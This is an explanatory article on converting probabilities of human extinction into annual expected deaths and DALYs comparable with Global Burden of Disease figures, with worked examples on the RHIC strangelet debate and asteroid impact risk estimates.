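# Converting extinction probabilities into annual expected deaths and DALYs

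## From a probability per century to deaths and DALYs per year

Estimates of human extinction risk usually give a probability over a long period, most often a century. Health researchers instead compare threats such as malaria and road crashes by the number of people each kills in a year, or by the years of healthy life each takes away, measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). A probability of extinction can be converted to these units too. Multiplying the chance that everyone dies this year by the number of people alive gives the expected deaths per year. Multiplying that by the average number of years those people would otherwise have had left gives very nearly the expected DALYs per year.

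People have done this calculation for a particle collider, asteroids, pandemics and AI. The calculation is short, and most of the difficulty comes from the inputs. Extinction can happen only once, which makes "per year" ambiguous. Health statistics also follow their own counting rules, and an extinction figure is fairly comparable with them only if it follows the same rules.

### Expected deaths, YLL and YLD

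Expected deaths are the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the number of deaths in each outcome multiplied by its probability. If a factory has a 1% chance this year of a fire that kills 10 people and a 0.1% chance of an explosion that kills 1,000, its expected deaths for the year are 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. In nearly all such years nobody would die, but over very many of them deaths would average about 1.1 per year. Extinction can happen only once, so its expected deaths are better used to compare risks than to forecast how many people will die in a given year.

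A DALY is one year of healthy life lost, whether to early death or to illness. The main source of DALY figures is the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), which estimates deaths and DALYs by cause for 204 countries and territories. Its 2023 round, in *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), builds the DALY from two parts:

- Years of life lost (YLL) = deaths × the years a person of that age had left
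- Years lived with disability (YLD) = people living with a condition × its disability weight
- DALYs = YLL + YLD

The disability weight runs from 0, for full health, to 1, for a state as bad as death. If 100 people live for a year with a condition of weight 0.2, together they account for 20 YLD.

For a risk that may or may not come about, the YLL part becomes a chain of three factors:

annual probability × people killed × average years lost per death = expected YLL per year

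The first two factors give expected deaths. The third converts deaths into years.

A blog post of 2016, *Potential Additions to the Global Burden of Disease Study*, ran exactly this chain for pandemics. Its author took a 3% chance of a pandemic each year, 62 million deaths, and a mean age at death of 37, at which the GBD's table then gave 49.58 remaining years. That makes 1.86 million expected deaths and about 92 million YLL per year. The method is sound, but the inputs do not belong together. The 3% comes from counting three pandemics in the twentieth century, those of 1918, 1957 and 1968. The 62 million comes from death records of 1918–20, by far the worst of the three, so the product treats every pandemic as a repeat of the worst one. A proper expected value would have given each size of pandemic its own probability. (The mean age comes from yet another outbreak, the flu of 2009.)

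The post also leaves out YLD. This would matter for a pandemic, where many people fall ill and survive, but it makes almost no difference for extinction, because people accrue YLD only while they are alive. If everyone on Earth spent a month dying, in a condition with a disability weight of 0.5, each person would add about 0.04 YLD, which is less than a thousandth of the roughly 50 YLL from their death. A disaster that killed half of humanity could add far more YLD, because the survivors could accumulate them for decades.

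The chain also doesn't work for some of the probabilities quoted in this field. Many forecasts concern existential catastrophe, which means extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some of those outcomes kill nobody, so putting the whole probability into the chain, with the world's population as the number killed, would overstate expected deaths.

### How the GBD counts a death

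The number of years of life lost to a death depends only on the person's age at death. The GBD's researchers take this number from a reference life table, which they use for every country. *Global Burden of Disease Study 2019 (GBD 2019) Reference Life Table*, from IHME, the University of Washington institute that coordinates the study, describes how they build the table. At each age, they take the lowest death rate observed in any location with more than 5 million people. They then calculate how long a person facing those rates would live. The 2023 round, reported in *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (2025), follows the same principle.

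So a death at 40 adds as many YLL in Chad as in Japan. The GBD 2010 version of the table gives a remaining life expectancy of 86.02 years at birth, 46.64 at age 40, 18.93 at 70 and 5.05 at 90. It never reaches zero, so every death adds some YLL, however old the person. No country's actual life expectancy is quite as high as the table's, so using actual life expectancies noticeably lowers the total when the entire world population dies.

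Each death also gets one cause. Under the International Classification of Diseases, the World Health Organization's coding system, this is the underlying cause, which set off the chain of events that ended in death. Where a death certificate gives only a vague or intermediate cause, the researchers reassign the death to a plausible underlying one. For example, HIV makes people more vulnerable to invasive salmonella infections, and some die of them. *The global burden of non-typhoidal salmonella invasive disease* estimates all deaths from such infections, but the GBD's final salmonella figure leaves out those attributable to HIV, which count under HIV.

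*Estimating global injuries morbidity and mortality* explains that the deaths from all the separate causes must add up to all the deaths in the population, and the rule ensures that they do. The paper for the 2015 round, *Global, regional, and national life expectancy, all-cause mortality, and cause-specific mortality*, explicitly distinguishes this from estimating how many deaths would not have happened without a given disease. The GBD does estimate how much smaller the burden would be if exposure to risk factors such as smoking and high blood pressure fell to the least harmful level, but it lists these counterfactual estimates separately. A fatal stroke brought on by high blood pressure appears in both lists, so adding the two lists together would count that death twice.

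The causes are nested in four levels. Level 1 has three broad groups: injuries, non-communicable diseases, and a group that combines communicable, maternal, neonatal and nutritional diseases. Level 2 splits these into 22 clusters, Level 3 splits the clusters into more specific causes, and Level 4 splits some of those again. For example, injuries include transport injuries, which include road injuries, which include pedestrian road injuries. Causes within a level do not overlap, as *Global, regional, and national age-sex specific mortality for 264 causes of death* sets out for the 2016 round.

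Rankings therefore depend on the level. Stroke and road injuries are both Level 3 causes and can appear in the same list. A list that puts stroke beside "transport injuries" mixes a single cause with a group of causes, and a cause can move several places just because someone has combined or split the others. Adding extinction to such a list requires choosing a level for it, and the GBD offers little guidance because its categories mostly describe what happened to the body. For example, it classifies deaths from the famine of China's Great Leap Forward as protein-energy malnutrition, regardless of what caused the famine.

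That last detail comes from *Supplementary appendix 1* (2025), the methods appendix to the GBD's 2023 mortality estimates, which also covers wars, natural disasters and sudden epidemics. The GBD calls these "fatal discontinuities", meaning events with no predictable trend. The researchers leave them out of the models of long-run mortality and afterwards add the deaths recorded in registries and databases, such as those of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program for wars. The estimates therefore include disasters only after they happen. COVID-19 had the highest age-standardised death rate of any Level 3 cause in 2021 and had fallen to 20th place by 2023, but it was absent from the 2018 ranking even though a pandemic was possible that year too.

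A risk of extinction contributes a similar number of expected deaths every year, although the recorded toll has been zero every year so far. Comparing that number with deaths from a GBD cause therefore means comparing a forecast with a count of deaths that have already happened. The comparison may still be useful, but the two figures would not match the records equally well.

The appendix also has a rule for disasters so deadly that the ordinary death rate plus the disaster's death rate could exceed 100% for some age group. The researchers lower the ordinary rate until the total no longer exceeds 100%, since each person can die only once. Extinction raises the same problem in an extreme form, because it would kill some people who were about to die of something else that year. This overlap hardly matters over a single year, since fewer than one person in a hundred dies in an ordinary year,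 but it matters a great deal over a century, because nearly everyone alive today will die within that time anyway.

### Turning a century into a year

Flood engineers have long converted between yearly and longer-term probabilities. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any one year. Ventura County Public Works' *Frequently Asked Questions on Flood Statistics* (2007) gives the chance of at least one such flood in 50 years as 39.5%, not the 50% from multiplying 1% by 50. The chance of a year without one is 0.99, so the chance of fifty such years in a row is 0.99^50, or 0.605, which leaves a 0.395 chance of at least one flood.

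The same reasoning run backwards turns a century probability into an annual one. Let P be the probability of extinction within 100 years, and let h be the annual probability, meaning the chance that extinction happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Assume a constant hazard, so that h is the same every year. Humanity gets through the century only by getting through each of its hundred years:

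(1 − h)^100 = 1 − P

and therefore

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/100)

For P = 10%, the hundredth root of 0.9 is 0.998947, so h is 0.001053, or 0.105% a year. Dividing P by 100 gives 0.1%. This shortcut underestimates h by more as P grows.

| Probability per century (P) | Annual probability under constant hazard (h) | P/100 | h × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01005% | 0.01% | 1.005% |
| 10% | 0.105% | 0.1% | 10.5% |
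| 50% | 0.69% | 0.5% | 69% |

It is tempting to call h the exact answer and P/100 an approximation to it. In fact they are exact answers to different questions.

The annual probability h is the risk of extinction this year, given that humanity has survived so far. Multiplying h by the number of people alive gives this year's expected deaths. P/100 is the average annual probability over the whole century, as assessed at its start. If P = 50%, the probability of extinction in the first year is 0.69%. The hundredth year is just as dangerous for anyone who reaches it, but there is only about an even chance that anyone does, so the probability assessed today of extinction in that year is about 0.35%. The yearly probabilities fall from 0.69% to about 0.35% over the century and add up to 50%, so their average is 0.5%. If the population stays the same size, multiplying it by P/100 gives the average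 number of expected deaths per year over the century.

Mixing the two up produces nonsense at high probabilities. Multiplying h by the population and then by 100 years gives the last column of the table, where a 50% chance of extinction yields expected deaths of 69% of the population, and a 99% chance yields about four and a half times the population. This multiplication counts repeat extinctions, but a population can die out only once. It would be correct for floods, because one rare flood does not make another less likely, as USGS's *100 year flood* points out, and a town that floods twice pays for the damage twice.

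The natural figure to compare with the GBD's deaths for a single year is h, while P/100 is the one to use for a total or average over the century. If P is 10% or less, the choice changes the result by about 5% at most, which is far less than the disagreement about P itself.

Assuming a constant hazard can shift the annual probability by far more. The hazard h depends on when in the century the danger falls, but P/100 does not. Suppose a 10% risk falls entirely in the second decade of the century. The annual probability is then zero for ten years, about 1.05% for the next ten, and zero for the remaining eighty. Spreading the risk evenly would understate it by a factor of ten in the dangerous years and assign some risk to all the others, which have none. A commenter on *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this problem about the philosopher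 Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century. Most of that figure comes from AI, which the commenter describes as a "step risk" and not a "state risk". A state risk, such as that of an asteroid impact, lasts as long as the world stays in some condition. A step risk comes from passing through a change and ends when the change is over. A constant hazard therefore suits state risks but can badly misdescribe step risks.

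The post makes a subtler objection. A constant hazard assumes that the forecaster knows the annual probability and that it is the same every year. A forecaster who does not know the probability should learn something from each year that passes safely, and the post recommends exchangeable models, which allow for that. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk is zero and a 50% chance that it is 20% per century. The overall risk is 10% per century, as before. But the annual probability starts at 0.111% and, if humanity survives to the hundredth year, falls to 0.099% by then, because survival is mild evidence that the risk was zero all along. The effect is small here, but it is larger when the nonzero risk is higher, because survival is then stronger evidence against it.

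Some estimates avoid the conversion by starting from a yearly figure. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years to conclude that the chance of extinction from natural causes in any given year is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. These bounds also assume a constant hazard. A species facing a risk of one in 87,000 a year would have roughly a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years, and at one in 14,000 the chance would be less than one in a million. Because these figures are upper bounds, any expected deaths calculated from them are upper bounds too.

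### A population of 1,000

An imaginary island has 1,000 inhabitants and no contact with anywhere else. The chance that something kills everyone on it within the next 100 years is 10%, with the same probability each year. Births and ordinary deaths keep the population's size and mix of ages steady. Remaining years of life come from the GBD's 2010 table.

| Age | People | Years left per person | YLL if all die |
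|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 76.27 | 22,881 |
| 40 | 500 | 46.64 | 23,320 |
| 70 | 200 | 18.93 | 3,786 |
| All | 1,000 | 49.99 (average) | 49,987 |

The annual probability is 0.105%. For 1,000 people, that is 1.05 expected deaths this year and, at an average of 49.99 years of life lost per death, 52.6 YLL. If everyone spent a month dying in a condition with a disability weight of 0.5, YLD would add 0.04, so the total is still 52.6 DALYs.

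Averaged over the century, a 10% risk gives 1 death and 50 YLL per year. This adds up to 100 deaths over the hundred years, or a tenth of the population, which matches the 10% chance that everyone dies. With a 50% risk, the same steps give 6.9 deaths and 345 YLL for this year, compared with a century average of 5 deaths and 250 YLL per year.

Suppose the island also has a heart disease that kills two people aged 70 each year, a loss of 37.9 YLL. Another 20 people live with the disease at a disability weight of 0.1, which adds 2 YLD, for a total of 39.9 DALYs a year. With the extinction risk back at 10%, heart disease causes more expected deaths a year than extinction (2 against 1.05), but extinction causes more expected DALYs (52.6 against 39.9) because it would also kill the ten-year-olds, who would lose more years of life than the 70-year-olds. If the island survives the century, it will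 have had 200 deaths from heart disease and none from extinction.

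## A particle collider: multiplying a tiny probability by the world's population

An extinction risk is easiest to convert into expected deaths when either everyone dies or nobody does. Physicists argued over such a risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, which smashed gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light.

The worry was that the collider might create strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A positively charged strangelet would gather electrons and stay harmlessly in whatever solid it landed in, but a negatively charged one would attract nuclei and might absorb them until it had consumed the Earth. This would require that strange matter be stable, that small negative strangelets exist, and that the collider be able to make them. Physicists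 thought each of these unlikely, but some wanted a safety argument that relied less on theory. They looked to cosmic rays, which have been causing similar collisions in space for billions of years.

### Where the 120 deaths come from

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, based their argument on exploding stars. If collisions between heavy nuclei can make dangerous strangelets, cosmic rays colliding in space must have made some already. Gas clouds would have carried these strangelets into newly forming stars, and any star containing one would end in something like a supernova.

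Let p be the chance that a single collision makes a dangerous strangelet. By their calculation, a star the size of the Sun would contain one with a probability of about 10^16 × p. A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars and fewer than five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets were adding another 50%. So p must be below 10^-19. RHIC was due to make about 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, which puts the chance of it destroying the Earth below

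2 × 10^10 × 10^-19 = 2 × 10^-9 per year

or 2 × 10^-8 (one in 50 million) over its planned ten years.

Dar and colleagues called this bound "safe and stringent". The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, disagreed, and restated it as expected deaths:

expected deaths = probability of catastrophe × world population

With 6 billion people, 2 × 10^-8 becomes 120 deaths over ten years, or 12 a year. (At probabilities this small, dividing by ten and the constant-hazard formula give the same answer.)

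Kent would call a risk negligible only if its expected deaths were well below one, so the probability of extinction over the whole experiment would have to be far below 1 in 6 billion, or about 1.7 × 10^-10. British rules on nuclear waste are stricter. As Kent read them, they accept at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people, which is 5 × 10^-6 expected deaths per year. For a risk that would kill everyone in the world, that limit corresponds to a probability of about 10^-15 per year.

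Kent also tried counting people who would never be born. If about 10 billion people would otherwise be alive at any time over the next billion years, each living 100 years, extinction would prevent 10^17 lives, and the limit drops to 10^-22 per year. The GBD counts only people who have died, so a figure meant for comparison with it has to leave these lives out.

### Expected deaths and the likeliest outcome

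RHIC could have killed either nobody or all 6 billion people in this way, but not 120. Even if the risk was as high as the bound allowed, there was a 99.999998% chance that nobody would die. As Kent acknowledged, the experiment was "expected" to kill nobody in the everyday sense of the word.

The figure of 120 deaths is an average over possible outcomes. Imagine 50 million planets, each with 6 billion people and a collider exactly as dangerous as the bound allows. On average, one planet would be destroyed. Its 6 billion deaths, divided by 50 million planets, come to 120 per planet, although no planet would have lost 120 people.

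Kent justified using this average with two principles. The first is that people are normally averse to risk, so a gamble is at least as bad as its average result. The second is that the deaths of N people are at least N times as bad as the death of one. Together these imply that a 2 × 10^-8 chance of killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 for certain. Kent guessed that most people would tolerate fewer than ten or so certain deaths for RHIC's physics, and thought it clear that the collider would never have been approved if it were certain to kill 120 people.

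Someone who thinks it reasonable to ignore very small probabilities will reject the first principle. That would change how much the 120 matters, but not the figure itself.

### An upper bound is not an estimate

A bigger problem with the 120 is that nobody had estimated the probability behind it. Suppose a surgeon has performed an operation 100 times without a death. The true death rate could still be as high as 3%, since at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of 100 successes in a row. But it could also be 0.1%, or zero. Multiplying 3% by next year's 200 patients gives six deaths, which would be a poor forecast because it is roughly the highest number consistent with the record.

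The figure of 120 is also an upper bound on RHIC's expected deaths. Kent stressed that the evidence was consistent with zero risk, and that the risk was zero if current theory was correct. He used the upper bound because he was asking whether it was reassuring enough without relying on theory.

The upper bound depends largely on what natural evidence is available. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, a revised version of a report that Brookhaven's director had commissioned, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues relied on the Moon's survival. Cosmic rays have struck its surface for about 5 billion years without turning it into strange matter. The bound depends on which of those collisions are similar enough to RHIC's to count. The last column gives the result of applying Kent's formula to each bound.

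| Collisions on the Moon that count | Upper bound on probability over ten years | Upper bound on expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Iron with iron, at lower energy than RHIC | 2 × 10^-11 | 0.12 |
| Gold or similar with iron, at lower energy | 2 × 10^-6 | 12,000 |
| Iron with iron, at RHIC's energy | 10^-5 | 60,000 |
| Gold or similar with iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 (no bound) | 6 billion |

Further down the table, the collisions are rarer on the Moon, so the Moon's survival is weaker evidence that RHIC is safe. This raises the expected deaths, even though RHIC is equally dangerous in every row.

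Dar and colleagues found that their method gave a safety margin about 53,000 times smaller for heavy-ion collisions at CERN's more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) than for those at RHIC, and advised improving on it. Taken at face value, that margin implies a bound of about 10^-4 per year, or more than 600,000 expected deaths a year. Yet Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, later concluded from RHIC's own data that the LHC would make strangelets, if they exist at all, at a lower rate than RHIC.

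Jaffe and colleagues came closer to an estimate by extrapolating from how often particles clumped together in earlier experiments. They got a probability of about 2 × 10^-35 that RHIC would ever make one typical dangerous strangelet, and they regarded even this as far too high. Under Kent's formula, that probability gives about 10^-25 expected deaths. This figure relies on a theory of how strangelets would form, so it doesn't contradict the 60,000 in the table, which is what remains possible if that theory is set aside.

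The Moon bounds are also too low to hold with 95% confidence. Kent pointed out in a note added in 2015 that if the risk were exactly at one of these bounds, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. For 95% confidence, the expected number has to be about three, which would triple the table's first three death figures.

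All of these bounds also depend on some theory. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, listed several ways they could fail. For example, strangelets might last long enough to start absorbing matter near the collider but decay in space well before reaching a star. The supernova rate would then provide no evidence about them. Jaffe and colleagues accepted that no purely empirical limit holds under every worst-case assumption. A bound of 2 × 10^-8 is therefore convincing only to someone who is almost that sure of the assumptions behind it.

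### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this problem into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X given A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose the report puts this at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flawed argument then contributes 10^-6 to the total probability, while the sound case contributes about 10^-9, so the total is about a thousand times what the report found. With a world population of 6.5 billion, expected deaths rise from 6.5 to about 6,500.

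The same correction can be tried on RHIC. Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in the argument from supernovae. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%. Suppose also that the risk is at the full 2 × 10^-8 if the argument is sound. The answer then depends on how likely disaster would be if it isn't:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Expected deaths added | Total expected deaths |
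|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 18 | 138 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,800 | about 1,900 |
| 1 in 100 | 180,000 | about 180,000 |

There is reasonable evidence that flaws are this common. Ord and colleagues cite a model of retractions in biomedical research, which implies that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Kent's own paper gave double the correct value for the probability behind the 60,000 deaths until he corrected it in 2015.

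Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argued that Earth's survival is weak evidence that colliders are safe, because nobody can observe their own planet having been destroyed. This argument has less force for strangelets, since astronomers could see other planets and stars that had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom derived a new bound for colliders of 10^-12 per year from the Earth's late formation. They reasoned that if catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that had formed earlier. Kent replied, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, that if catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years is the same whenever it formed, so the Earth's formation date is no evidence about the rate.

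The chance of disaster given a flaw is much harder to judge, and Ord and colleagues admitted that there is very little to go on. A mistake in a safety argument does not make the collider dangerous. Jaffe and colleagues had already observed that the assumptions needed to defeat the cosmic-ray bounds would not make dangerous strangelets more likely. If the supernova argument failed, the theoretical reasons for doubting that strangelets could form would mostly still stand, and the right figure might be far below one in a million. The correction would then hardly matter. But the two kinds of argument share some physics, as Kent noted, so a single error could weaken both. The formula shows that a reported probability can be much too low, but we can't use it to calculate a better one because nobody knows the chance of disaster given a flaw.

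For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from a limit on expected deaths, such as 1,000. To stay below that limit, the chance that the safety argument was flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it was, would have to be below 1.5 × 10^-7. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument.

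A safety case is much more reliable when it rests on several independent arguments instead of one. The case against dangerous black holes at the LHC had three parts. Black holes that small should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, so the Earth would already have trapped and survived the ones that cosmic rays made long ago. And if they could lose their charge, any that grew fast enough to be dangerous would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each part had a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million.

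### What the physicists replied

Álvaro De Rújula, one of the three physicists behind the supernova bound, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent took this as a sign that the physicists did not understand risk analysis. A fairer reading is that De Rújula was objecting to treating a bound as an estimate. But Dar and colleagues had done something similar when they concluded that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. At a risk of 2 × 10^-9 per year, which their bound does not exclude, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%.

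The first version of Jaffe and colleagues' report said that bounds as weak as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, they removed such remarks and relied on the theoretical case. They declined to say what risk would be acceptable or to weigh the probability against the severity. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law review article, sided with Kent and said both papers contained serious errors that had played down the risk.

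For the LHC, Ellis and colleagues found no basis for any conceivable threat. They calculated that cosmic-ray collisions across the visible universe had already amounted to about 10^31 LHC research programmes. That is far stronger evidence than the Moon provides, but the formula for flawed arguments still applies. A finding of no risk makes P(X given A) zero and leaves the second term, which is the probability that the argument is flawed multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if it is.

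### Ages, timing and repeated exposure

Kent's calculation stops at deaths. It ignores ages and years of life lost, so a newborn and a 90-year-old each count as one.

It also assumes the people who would die are those alive now. Dar and colleagues gave a weaker bound, 2 × 10^-6 over ten years of running, for a strangelet that took up to billions of years to consume the Earth. Kent's formula would give 12,000 expected deaths for that bound, but the victims might be people born hundreds of millions of years from now, and we have no reason to think there would be 6 billion of them.

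Finally, the figure of 120 expected deaths covers ten years of running. RHIC ran from the summer of 2000 until 6 February 2026, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026). At 12 expected deaths a year, 25 years would give 300 expected deaths, and even that assumes the planned rate of collisions. In the final run alone, one detector recorded 40 billion snapshots of gold collisions, twice the number Dar and colleagues assumed for a whole year.

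## Asteroid impacts: 91 expected deaths a year in a table beside malaria

Kent needed only one multiplication for the collider, because it would kill either everyone or nobody. Asteroids range from rocks that burn up harmlessly to ones that could wipe out humanity, so each size needs its own annual probability and death toll.

In 1994 the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison published a list in *Nature* of the odds of dying from various causes in the United States. They put a car accident at 1 in 100, a plane crash at 1 in 20,000 and botulism at 1 in 3 million. Later accounts disagree about the odds they gave for asteroids and comets. The Planetary Society's *Sizing Up the Threat from Near-Earth Objects (NEOs)* reprints the list with 1 in 40,000. Philip Ball's newspaper report on the paper, *Beware bolts from the blue*, equates the chance with that of dying in a plane crash,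 which would make it 1 in 20,000. *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993), a draft book chapter that sets out the calculation, also gives 1 in 20,000.

The difference comes from how often each calculation assumes a large asteroid hits. Both assume an impact that ruins harvests worldwide and kills about a quarter of humanity. The Planetary Society's article assumes one such impact every million years, which gives each person a 1 in 4 million chance of dying this way in any year, or 1 in 40,000 over a lifetime rounded up to 100 years. Morrison and colleagues assumed two per million years, which doubles the risk. The figure in *Nature* was therefore almost certainly 1 in 20,000.

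Neither figure is precise. Nobody knows how large an impact has to be to ruin harvests worldwide, so Morrison and colleagues allowed for the required energy being ten times higher or lower, which gave lifetime odds from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000. Earlier estimates were even less certain. Chapman and Morrison report in *Risk to Civilization* that a 1981 workshop estimated the chance of an impact destroying civilisation at 1 in 100,000 per year, but that it could conceivably have been as high as 1 in 3,000 or as low as 1 in 10 million.

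### Adding up the sizes

To get expected deaths per year, Morrison and colleagues divided impacts into size classes, multiplied the yearly frequency of each class by the average number of deaths per impact, and listed the results:

| Diameter | Main effect | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 m | Breaks up high in the atmosphere | Under 1 |
| 50–300 m | Local blast | 20 |
| 300 m–2 km, on land | Regional destruction | 30 |
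| 300 m–2 km, at sea | Tsunamis | 300 (very uncertain) |
| 2–4 km | Worldwide crop failure | 3,000 |
| Over 4 km | Mass extinction of species | Under 300 |

The 3,000 expected deaths a year come from two impacts per million years, each killing 1.5 billion people. Larger asteroids would kill more people per impact, but they are so much rarer that they add less to the total. An object about 10 km across, like the one that killed the dinosaurs, hits roughly once in 100 million years. If it killed all 5 billion people then alive, it would add only 50 expected deaths a year, less than 2% of the total. Most of the expected deaths from asteroids therefore come from impacts that would not cause human extinction.

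The 2016 blog post on pandemics did not divide them by size in this way, but pandemic modellers can do the same calculation with a curve of frequency against severity.

A table like this is easy to misread. Alan Harris, another planetary scientist, published a similar one in 2006, with four size classes contributing 25, 200, 1,000 and 65 deaths a year, or 1,290 in all. To get the 65, he divided the deaths from an impact that happens once in 100 million years by 100 million. In *Murder by Rifle vs. Death by Meteor*, the blogger Charles Petzold (2019) multiplied the 65 by 80 years and divided by 100 million again, reasoning that such an impact will probably not happen in anyone's lifetime. He treated the other classes the same way. Counting the rarity twice cut the total from 1,290 to 3.64, and an American's lifetime odds from 1 in 60,000 to about 1 in 20 million.

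### The model behind the 91

The best-known version of this calculation is in the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), a report by a US scientific committee on finding and deflecting asteroids. It used Harris's newer estimate of 91 expected deaths a year worldwide.

For smaller asteroids, the model simulates impacts at random places on a map of the world's population. An earlier study of this kind found that three quarters of impacts kill nobody, because they hit the ocean or empty land. The model sets a catastrophe threshold at a diameter of 1.5 km. Above that size, the location matters much less, because most victims die from the effects on climate and harvests. Deaths start at 10% of the world's population and rise to 100% for asteroids larger than 10 km.

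About half of the 91 deaths come from above the threshold, and this half is simple enough to check by hand. Mark Boslough (2010), in *Minority Opinion*, a dissent printed as an appendix to the report, cited Harris's estimate that about 30 asteroids larger than 1.5 km remained undiscovered. An average near-Earth object hits the Earth with a probability of about 1.6 × 10^-9 per year, so the annual probability that one of the 30 does is

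30 × 1.6 × 10^-9 = 4.8 × 10^-8

or one impact in about 21 million years. At the threshold, an impact kills 10% of the 6.8 billion people then alive, or 680 million:

4.8 × 10^-8 × 680 million = 33 expected deaths per year

Asteroids above the threshold kill more than 10%, so the average has to be higher. A billion deaths per impact gives 48 deaths a year, about half of 91.

Boslough gave 3 km as the best estimate of the threshold, and astronomers had already found every near-Earth object that large, apart from comets with very long orbits. With a 3 km threshold, nearly all of the 48 expected deaths would disappear, and the total would be closer to 50 than to 91.

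Extinction accounts for almost none of the 91 expected deaths a year. Before any surveys, one impact by a 10 km object every 100 million years would have meant 68 expected deaths a year in a population of 6.8 billion. But astronomers have found the asteroids of that size, and none is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. Long-period comets are still a risk, and astronomers may see one only months before it hits. The committee estimated that these comets made up less than 1% of the original risk, or roughly ten deaths a year at most, and that includes comets too small to kill everyone.

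### How surveys took the figure from 1,000 to 91

Estimates of the expected deaths fell in two stages, the first because of better inputs. *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth* (Chapman, 2004) reported that the estimate had fallen from 3,000 a year to about 1,000, because large asteroids were less numerous than astronomers had thought and the estimated threshold for a worldwide disaster had risen.

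The second stage accounted for asteroids that astronomers had already found. NASA's Spaceguard Survey set out to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 1 km across. By 2010 astronomers had found nearly 85% of them and calculated that none of those found would hit the Earth within a century. Harris excluded those objects, which reduced expected deaths from more than 1,000 a year to 91.

The survey didn't move any asteroids. Each one either will hit the Earth this century or won't, and the probability describes what astronomers know about it. Harris gave Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes* a version in round numbers, in which a large impact kills a billion people about once in a million years. That is a 1 in 10,000 chance this century, and 1,000 expected deaths a year. Now suppose astronomers find every large asteroid and work out its path. There are two possible results:

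- With a probability of 9,999 in 10,000, none is on course to hit, and expected deaths from large impacts fall to zero.
- With a probability of 1 in 10,000, one is on course to hit, and expected deaths rise to a billion over the century, or 10 million a year, unless someone can deflect it.

The probability-weighted average of the two is still 1,000 deaths a year, so the survey could not have been expected to lower the figure on average. The figure fell because the survey brought good news, which was always very likely. According to Harris, astronomers had covered about 90% of this risk, which leaves about 100 deaths a year.

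The figure of 91 deaths a year is good for comparison with this year's deaths from other causes, but not for the long run, because astronomers have ruled out impacts by the known asteroids for only about a century. The committee called it a long-term statistical average, which is misleading. Over a million years, the known asteroids would become dangerous again and the average would return to about 1,000 deaths a year, assuming the same population and no deflection.

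The estimated lifetime odds of dying from an asteroid impact fell along with expected deaths. The 1994 estimate was 1 in 20,000, and by 2008 Harris put the odds at about 1 in 700,000 (Slate, 2008). An older figure can therefore be badly out of date even if it was correct when calculated.

Later estimates have not fallen steadily, however. Chapman had projected 155 deaths a year once Spaceguard met its goal, with a range of 36 to 813. Stokes, Barbee and colleagues (2017), in *Report of the Near-Earth Object Science Definition Team*, an update for NASA, projected about 180 casualties a year for 2023, twice the 2010 figure despite many more years of searching. They attributed 95% of the risk to worldwide climate effects, compared with about half in 2010. They also included injuries in their damage estimate, which may explain part of the increase. But they had rebuilt the damage model as well,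 and such changes can easily outweigh the effect of several years of discoveries.

### Sharks, asteroids and malaria in one list

The 2010 committee put the 91 into a table of expected deaths per year from various causes worldwide. These are its main rows, with the basis for each according to the committee's own note:

| Cause | Expected deaths per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shark attacks | 3–7 | Past reported deaths, projected forward |
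| Asteroids | 91 | Model of possible impacts |
| Earthquakes | 36,000 | Past reported deaths, projected forward |
| Malaria | 1,000,000 | Deaths assigned to a cause by inference |
| Traffic accidents | 1,200,000 | Past reported deaths, projected forward |
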